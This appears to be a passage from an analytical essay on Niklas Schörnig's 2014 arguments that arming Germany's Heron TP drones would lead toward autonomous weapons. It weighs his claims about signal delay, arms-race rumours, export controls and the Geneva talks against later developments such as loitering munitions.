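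Franke also objects that Germany is not a role model. Many countries, including European partners, bought armed drones while Germany was still debating, and she sees little sign that Germany's decision would have affected theirs. Schörnig had not claimed that it would. In his paper, he treats the spread of armed drones as a worldwide trend, and his warnings would apply almost equally if Germany bought none.

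Cheap drones proved him right sooner than expensive ones did. In Mosul in 2017, according to the research service, opponents of the Iraqi army and its allies sent at least 82 drones against them within 24 hours. The Islamic State had also learned to drop grenades from small drones. CNTR Monitor reports that both sides in Ukraine used tens of thousands of small drones in 2023, and that six to ten were enough, on average, to destroy a Russian tank. Much of this technology comes from the civilian market, so leaving the Heron TP unarmed would not have stopped this development.

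### The limits he wanted

Schörnig thought a complete ban on remotely piloted armed drones was unrealistic. States had rarely managed to outlaw a weapon that armies already used, and most of the successes concerned weapons of mass destruction. Landmines are a partial exception. Most states have joined the treaty banning them, but the United States, Russia and China never did, and several of Russia's neighbours have since left it.

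He therefore proposed limits that would let states keep their drones. Greater openness about the drones could calm the fears of heavily armed neighbours. A cap on range or payload would make it harder to strike deep inside another country, though he named no figures. A binding promise to use armed drones only for close air support would rule out targeted killing and attacks on leaders. Such a promise would be hard to verify because the same aircraft can carry out all three kinds of mission. A state's reasons for having armed drones can also change over time, as the German ministry's case for the missiles did between 2020 and 2022.

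Stricter export rules could build on an existing agreement, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems* describes it as a voluntary understanding among 35 states. Its members agreed to a strong presumption against exporting missiles or drones that can carry more than 500 kilograms over more than 300 kilometres. The Heron TP can carry 2.7 tonnes and fly over 1,000 kilometres. By 2017 some people wanted the regime to drop drones and cover only missiles. In *Preserve Past Achievements!*, a PRIF report, Schörnig (2017) warned against weakening the regime before a broader agreement could replace it.

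The American political scientist Michael Horowitz (2017) argued the opposite in the same year. He said armed drones were spreading anyway, many of them from China, and that if the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) visibly failed to control them, it would lose authority over missiles too. He suggested treating drones like crewed aircraft. China's role is a serious problem for Schörnig's position. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2020), China sold relatively cheap armed drones, especially in the Middle East, and stayed outside the MTCR. Turkey built its own drone industry after failing to get American models and became a major exporter, so strict rules among some suppliers had helped to create new ones.

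US policy moved towards Horowitz's view. From 2017 the United States proposed looser rules for drones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), and advocates of the change complained of foreign competition. In 2020 it decided on its own to stop applying the strictest rule to drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper. In September 2025 it began to treat advanced military drones as conventional aircraft, according to *The US Reinterpretation of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, a paper from the Indian military think tank CENJOWS. The broader agreement that Schörnig had wanted first does not exist. He returned to the subject in *Unmanned Systems* (2019), a textbook chapter on arms control.

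In 2014 he hoped that Germany would take the lead. He told the committee that it had a very good reputation in arms control and should act as a "norm entrepreneur", a state that campaigns for a new rule until others accept it. He wanted this whether or not Germany bought armed drones, which makes sense if the danger comes from their spread around the world. He also admitted that he saw no international sign of any of the limits he proposed. Franke's doubt about Germany as a role model weakens his argument, because if Germany's own restraint does not influence other countries, its campaigning may not persuade them either. Germany did start an initiative in 2020 for international principles on the military use of armed drones, but CNTR Monitor reports that it was soon quietly dropped.

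## Why did he think armed drones would lead to autonomous weapons?

Schörnig told the defence committee that armed drones meant "the first step onto a slippery slope", which would lead "almost inevitably" to lethal autonomous weapons unless politicians acted to prevent it. He supported a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons. He had more hope of stopping them than of stopping remotely piloted ones, because in 2014 no state yet had a fully autonomous weapon for use against people.

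Officials in Berlin and Washington promised that a human would always decide, which can mean two things. A human "in the loop" must order each attack, while a human "on the loop" only supervises the weapon and can stop it. The US defence department calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and attack targets by itself once switched on, even if a supervisor can stop it. Two months after the hearing, APuZ (2014), a journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, published a longer article by Schörnig on automated warfare that used this definition.

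### The delay in the control signal

Put together from the two texts of 2014, his main argument runs as follows:

1. A drone has no pilot whose body limits its movements, so engineers can build one that turns harder than any crewed jet. They can also make it harder to detect by radar.
2. These abilities hardly matter for protecting a patrol. They matter in contested airspace, against fighters and air defences, where there may be only fractions of a second to decide.
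3. The control signal between the ground station and a distant drone takes about one to two seconds.
4. A drone that waits for its operator therefore loses the advantage its designers gave it.
5. Armed forces that want the full advantage must hand decisions to the onboard computer, in the end including the decision to fire at people.

An air defence missile flying at four times the speed of sound covers about 1.2 kilometres a second at high altitude. It would come 1.2 to 2.4 kilometres closer during the delay before the drone began to turn. If the drone's sensors detected the missile 12 kilometres away, the operator would have about ten seconds in all, and the delay could use up two of them.

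In APuZ, Schörnig gave a shorter delay of at least a quarter to half a second in one direction, not counting the operator's reaction. The two figures are compatible. A signal travelling at the speed of light needs about 0.24 seconds to reach a geostationary satellite, some 36,000 kilometres above the equator, and come back down. The drone's picture has to make that trip to the operator and the command has to make it back, so the total delay is between half a second and a second, not counting the time the operator takes to react or computers take to process the video.

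Low-orbit satellites have since made part of this delay avoidable. Starlink's, for example, fly at about 550 kilometres and cut the signal's travel time to a few hundredths of a second. The operator still needs time to react, but so does a pilot in a cockpit. A remotely piloted drone is therefore at less of a disadvantage against a crewed jet than Schörnig's figures suggest, though it would still react more slowly than an autonomous drone.

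The last step of the argument is the weakest. Evading a missile does not require a decision to kill, so a computer could fly the aircraft and a human could still approve the target, perhaps minutes in advance. In 2025 the German defence company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested a similar arrangement. Helsing's software flew a Gripen fighter through mock combat and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The test shows that flying and firing can be separate decisions, though it did not examine signal delay because the pilot was on board.

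Schörnig would probably have answered that such an approval is worth little. He noted in APuZ that fighter pilots already rely almost entirely on their onboard systems to identify an enemy before they launch a self-guiding missile, because flying close enough to look is too dangerous. He also cited research showing that people tend to accept a computer's suggestions, even implausible ones, without checking them, especially when they are busy. If the human merely approves whatever the computer suggests, an army has a military reason to leave the human out.

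One of his examples fits this argument badly, because human control failed for reasons other than too much trust in a computer. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Schörnig wrote that the ship's AEGIS air defence system had classified the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and that it was unclear whether the crew had confirmed the attack or merely failed to stop it. The US Navy's investigation found that the captain had ordered the attack, and that the crew, under stress, had misread data the system had recorded correctly.

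He also considered a compromise in which the pilot of a crewed aircraft directs several nearby drones by direct radio link instead of through a satellite. He rejected it because the pilot would have too much to do and could not stay in the air as long as the drones. An enemy could jam this radio link too, and would probably shoot at the crewed aircraft first, which would leave the drones without a commander.

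Air forces have nevertheless chosen this compromise. The Future Combat Air System, which Germany planned with France and Spain, was to combine a crewed fighter with drones, and in 2025 the United States flew two prototypes of drones meant to accompany its fighters. The fast drones on which Schörnig's argument depends have arrived more slowly than he expected. He cited the X-47B, an experimental American aircraft, because it had landed on an aircraft carrier by itself in 2013, but it never became a combat drone, and the US Navy decided to build an unmanned tanker instead.

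### What a rumour could do

His other argument, which does not depend on fast aircraft, was about arms races. In March 2013 Schörnig wrote that the promise of human control would probably fail as soon as there were rumours that another state was making its drones autonomous to gain an advantage. He thought supporters of drones who asked why anyone would want such weapons misunderstood arms races, in which a government can build a weapon it dislikes for fear that a rival will have it first.

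Schörnig expected a "race to the bottom", in which each side dropped safeguards because it suspected the other of having done so. He found the same fear in an official American document from 2010, in which the US Air Force's chief scientist warned that adversaries might use highly autonomous systems without the tests that the Air Force required, and gain capabilities that Americans denied themselves. This fear was also behind his main objection to Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who wanted to program robots to obey the law of war. Schörnig argued that even if Arkin succeeded, armed forces might remove the restrictions once these seemed to put them at a disadvantage.

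This argument explains why official assurances did little to calm Schörnig. It is also too sweeping, because it implies that states could never keep a promise that requires them to give up a military advantage. Most states have kept the ban on chemical weapons, though Syria's use of them shows that such a ban has limits. Schörnig allowed for such restraint when he wrote that politicians could still steer against the trend.

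The fear of rivals creates a difficulty for the ban he wanted, because a ban that nobody can check would not end the rumours. Inspectors can count aircraft, but as he pointed out, whether a drone waits for a human order depends mostly on its software. He mentioned two possible remedies. States could store flight data in a sealed recorder and hand it over if others suspected an autonomous attack. Alternatively, the ban could become a norm strong enough to influence even states outside it, as he thought the landmine treaty had done. The recorder would help only after an attack, when the rival might already have responded in kind.

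### Would the Heron TP have started it?

The Heron TP is slow, and nobody planned to use it in air combat. A crew in the area of operations could also fly it by direct radio when it was close enough, which avoided the satellite delay. The delay argument therefore gives no reason to expect that arming this aircraft would make it autonomous. The defence ministry replied in 2020 that the Heron TP was remotely piloted, that a human would always decide on an attack, and that it rejected autonomous weapons. This described the aircraft fairly, but Schörnig had warned about its successors.

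Wandel (2015) rejected the slippery-slope argument in *Kampfdrohnen*, a paper for the Federal Academy for Security Policy. He thought it untenable to claim that anyone who wanted combat drones "automatically" wanted fully autonomous combat robots too. Leading officers, including the head of the air force, had spoken out against autonomous killing, and the Pentagon had issued limits on it. Wandel also pointed out that Germany expected an especially high degree of automation in a high-altitude surveillance drone that it did not intend to arm.

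That last observation weakens Schörnig's argument more than the others do. He expected buyers of armed drones to give in later to pressure for autonomous ones, so quoting their present intentions does not answer him. But if automation advances just as fast in unarmed aircraft, arming drones is not what causes it.

In Schörnig's own examples, too, weapons moved towards machine decisions independently of armed drones. Since the late 1970s American warships have carried Phalanx, a gun that detects and shoots at incoming missiles faster than any human could. The Bundeswehr's MANTIS system, which protects bases against rockets and mortar shells, has a mode in which the operator no longer has to approve the shot. These weapons mostly fire at objects, which makes them easier to defend ethically. In 2019 the Dutch peace organisation PAX applied the image of a slippery slope to companies making many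 kinds of weapons, as Augen geradeaus!'s *DroneWatch* (2019) reported.

Frank Sauer, who had written the *Killer drones* article with Schörnig, compared armed drones to a gateway drug. The title of his 2014 article on the German debate, *Einstiegsdrohnen* ("entry-level drones"), is a pun on *Einstiegsdroge* ("gateway drug"). Many people who take hard drugs tried softer ones first, but this alone does not show that one led to the other. Likewise, armed forces interested in unmanned weapons will probably buy remotely piloted ones before autonomous ones, whether or not the first purchase causes the second.

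In *Autonome Waffensysteme*, Sauer (2014) explained why armed forces might want autonomy. A control link adds delay, and it can reveal the drone's position or let an enemy jam the link or hijack the drone. These problems affect any remotely controlled weapon, regardless of what Germany had bought before.

Anja Dahlmann of SWP took a position between Schörnig's and the ministry's. In *Heron TP*, Dahlmann (2020) argued that arming the five Heron TPs was not much riskier than arming other systems and brought only modest benefits. She worried that Germany would gain experience with armed drones and then move on to the Eurodrone and the Future Combat Air System, with engineers shifting one function after another from the ground station to the aircraft. She wrote that neither the next drone nor the one after it would be fully autonomous, but that there would be many grey areas along the way.

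This is a more careful version of the slippery slope argument. It doesn't depend on dogfights, and it allows for parliament to intervene at each step. Dahlmann noted in 2020 that the Bundestag had never passed a resolution on autonomous weapons and that the foreign and defence ministries jointly determined Germany's position. She wanted parliament to use the vote on the Heron TP to set a clear limit on such weapons. Rejecting the drone's missiles would not have set that limit by itself, and a rule on human control covering all weapons could set it while leaving the Heron TP armed.

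### The ethics of machines that kill

By 2017 Schörnig had become more pessimistic about remotely piloted drones. He and Bernhard Koch wrote that most people in the debate now asked when states should use them rather than whether they should, and that it was probably too late to regulate their use or contain their spread. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, still met broad resistance. This observation fits poorly with the slippery-slope argument, because it suggests that people can get used to one weapon and still reject the other.

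Koch and Schörnig judged autonomous weapons by the same two versions of just war theory that they applied to drones. The traditional version, which they associate with the American philosopher Michael Walzer, treats war as a conflict between political communities in which soldiers on both sides may kill each other within the rules. It does not rule out a machine that can reliably tell soldiers from civilians and keep civilian harm proportionate. No machine could do this in 2017, but that objection would disappear if the technology improved.

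Revisionist theorists such as Jeff McMahan start from individual self-defence and permit killing only when no less harmful means would stop an unjust attack. On this view, an autonomous robot would first have to try to capture its opponent, especially because it has no life to protect. Schörnig had raised a similar problem in APuZ after an Iranian jet fired at an American surveillance drone in 2012 and missed. He asked whether merely protecting a drone could ever justify killing a pilot.

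Koch and Schörnig were not persuaded by two common objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that a machine must not "decide" over life and death. They replied that a machine does not decide in the sense that a person does, and that someone who cares only about results might prefer the machine if it made fewer mistakes, much as patients would choose a surgical robot if it had a better record than the surgeon. The second objection is that nobody would be responsible for a wrongful killing. Koch and Schörnig replied that societies create responsibility through laws and institutions, and might agree on who should bear it in this case.

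Koch and Schörnig thought the main objection was probably a simpler one, about risk. Nobody knows what would happen if the autonomous weapons of two hostile states met, and each might set off the other. Schörnig had illustrated this in 2014 with two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until a book cost more than 23 million dollars. A person would have noticed at once that the price was absurd. Koch and Schörnig argued for caution when a risk is very large, even if the benefits are large too, because people who gain nothing from a weapon may suffer the damage. Better sensors would not remove this objection, because it does not depend on today's machines being bad at telling civilians from soldiers. But it is much stronger against large systems that could start a war than against a small drone that attacks a tank already at the front.

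### The talks in Geneva

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, first discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014. Schörnig was encouraged that no state defended developing them, although only five called for an immediate ban and the United States, Israel and the Czech Republic saw possible advantages. Many states, including Germany, supported the idea of "meaningful human control", though he acknowledged that nobody had settled what "meaningful" meant. He urged Germany to take a more active part. Defence minister Ursula von der Leyen had spoken in favour of a ban in the Bundestag, which gave him hope that Germany would do so.

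Three years later, he and Koch complained that even critical states such as Germany had not clearly committed to a ban. The states had set up a formal group of experts, but its first meeting, in November 2017, lasted five days, and participants mostly repeated known positions. Schörnig and Koch were still cautiously optimistic because no state was campaigning hard against a ban.

That did not last. The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a treaty, and Russia in particular has opposed new binding rules. In an essay written after the invasion of Ukraine, Sauer called an agreement that included the permanent members of the Security Council more than unlikely in the foreseeable future. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the UN General Assembly for further consultations on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The expert group in Geneva had until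 the convention's review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. I did not find the outcome of that conference. Germany favours banning weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulating the rest, which is narrower than the ban Schörnig had in mind.

### Loitering munitions and jammed radios

In February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved the purchase of loitering munitions from Helsing and Stark Defence, two young German companies. A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles, finds a target and destroys itself when it hits. Helsing's HX-2 weighs about 12 kilograms and flies up to 100 kilometres. Helsing says the drone can search for a target, recognise it again and attack it even without a radio signal, and that a human operator can stay "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions.

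In 2014 Schörnig called promises of a human "in" or at least "on" the loop questionable, and the company's wording covers both, though they differ considerably. If an operator picks out a tank and the drone loses contact during its final approach, a human has chosen the target and the software only completes the attack. If the drone searches an area and picks a tank by itself, it is an autonomous weapon by the American definition, and a supervisor could not stop it while the radio was jammed. The same aircraft could do either, depending on its software and orders.

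Germany officially holds that a human must decide on the use of lethal force. But Sauer found that the country still lacked an up-to-date, binding strategy for autonomy in weapons, and he wanted it to stop waiting for the talks in Geneva. Until such a strategy exists, the limits on these munitions depend largely on the ministry's instructions, which are easier to change than a law.

The HX-2 is much slower than the fast jets in Schörnig's main argument. At its top speed of about 220 kilometres an hour, it would travel only some 120 metres during a two-second delay. Its designers needed autonomy mainly because enemies jam radio signals. Metis' *Unbemannte Systeme* (2022) describes how commercial quadcopters found targets for the artillery in Ukraine. Pilots flew these drones by radio, and both armies learned to disrupt the connection. Manufacturers responded with software that keeps a drone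 on its target after the signal is lost.

Schörnig anticipated this, though he gave it less space than the delay. He wrote in APuZ that drones abandoned their mission and flew home when their link failed, which gave armed forces a further reason to want full autonomy. He also noted that armed forces wanted one person to supervise several drones instead of steering one. Cheap mass production makes that more attractive, because an army that can afford thousands of drones may not have enough pilots to steer each one. His statement to the defence committee, which members of parliament were more likely to read, mentions only the delay.

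Even jamming does not make autonomy inevitable. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which is immune to radio jamming and keeps the pilot in control until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it does not suit a weapon meant to fly 100 kilometres.

Germany's loitering munitions came from new companies and from the experience of a war in which large armed drones soon played a minor part, not from the Heron TP. The vote of April 2022 may have made later votes on armed drones easier, since it ended a dispute that had lasted almost ten years. But Russia's invasion led to both purchases, and Germany would have had much the same reasons to buy loitering munitions if it had never armed the Heron TP.
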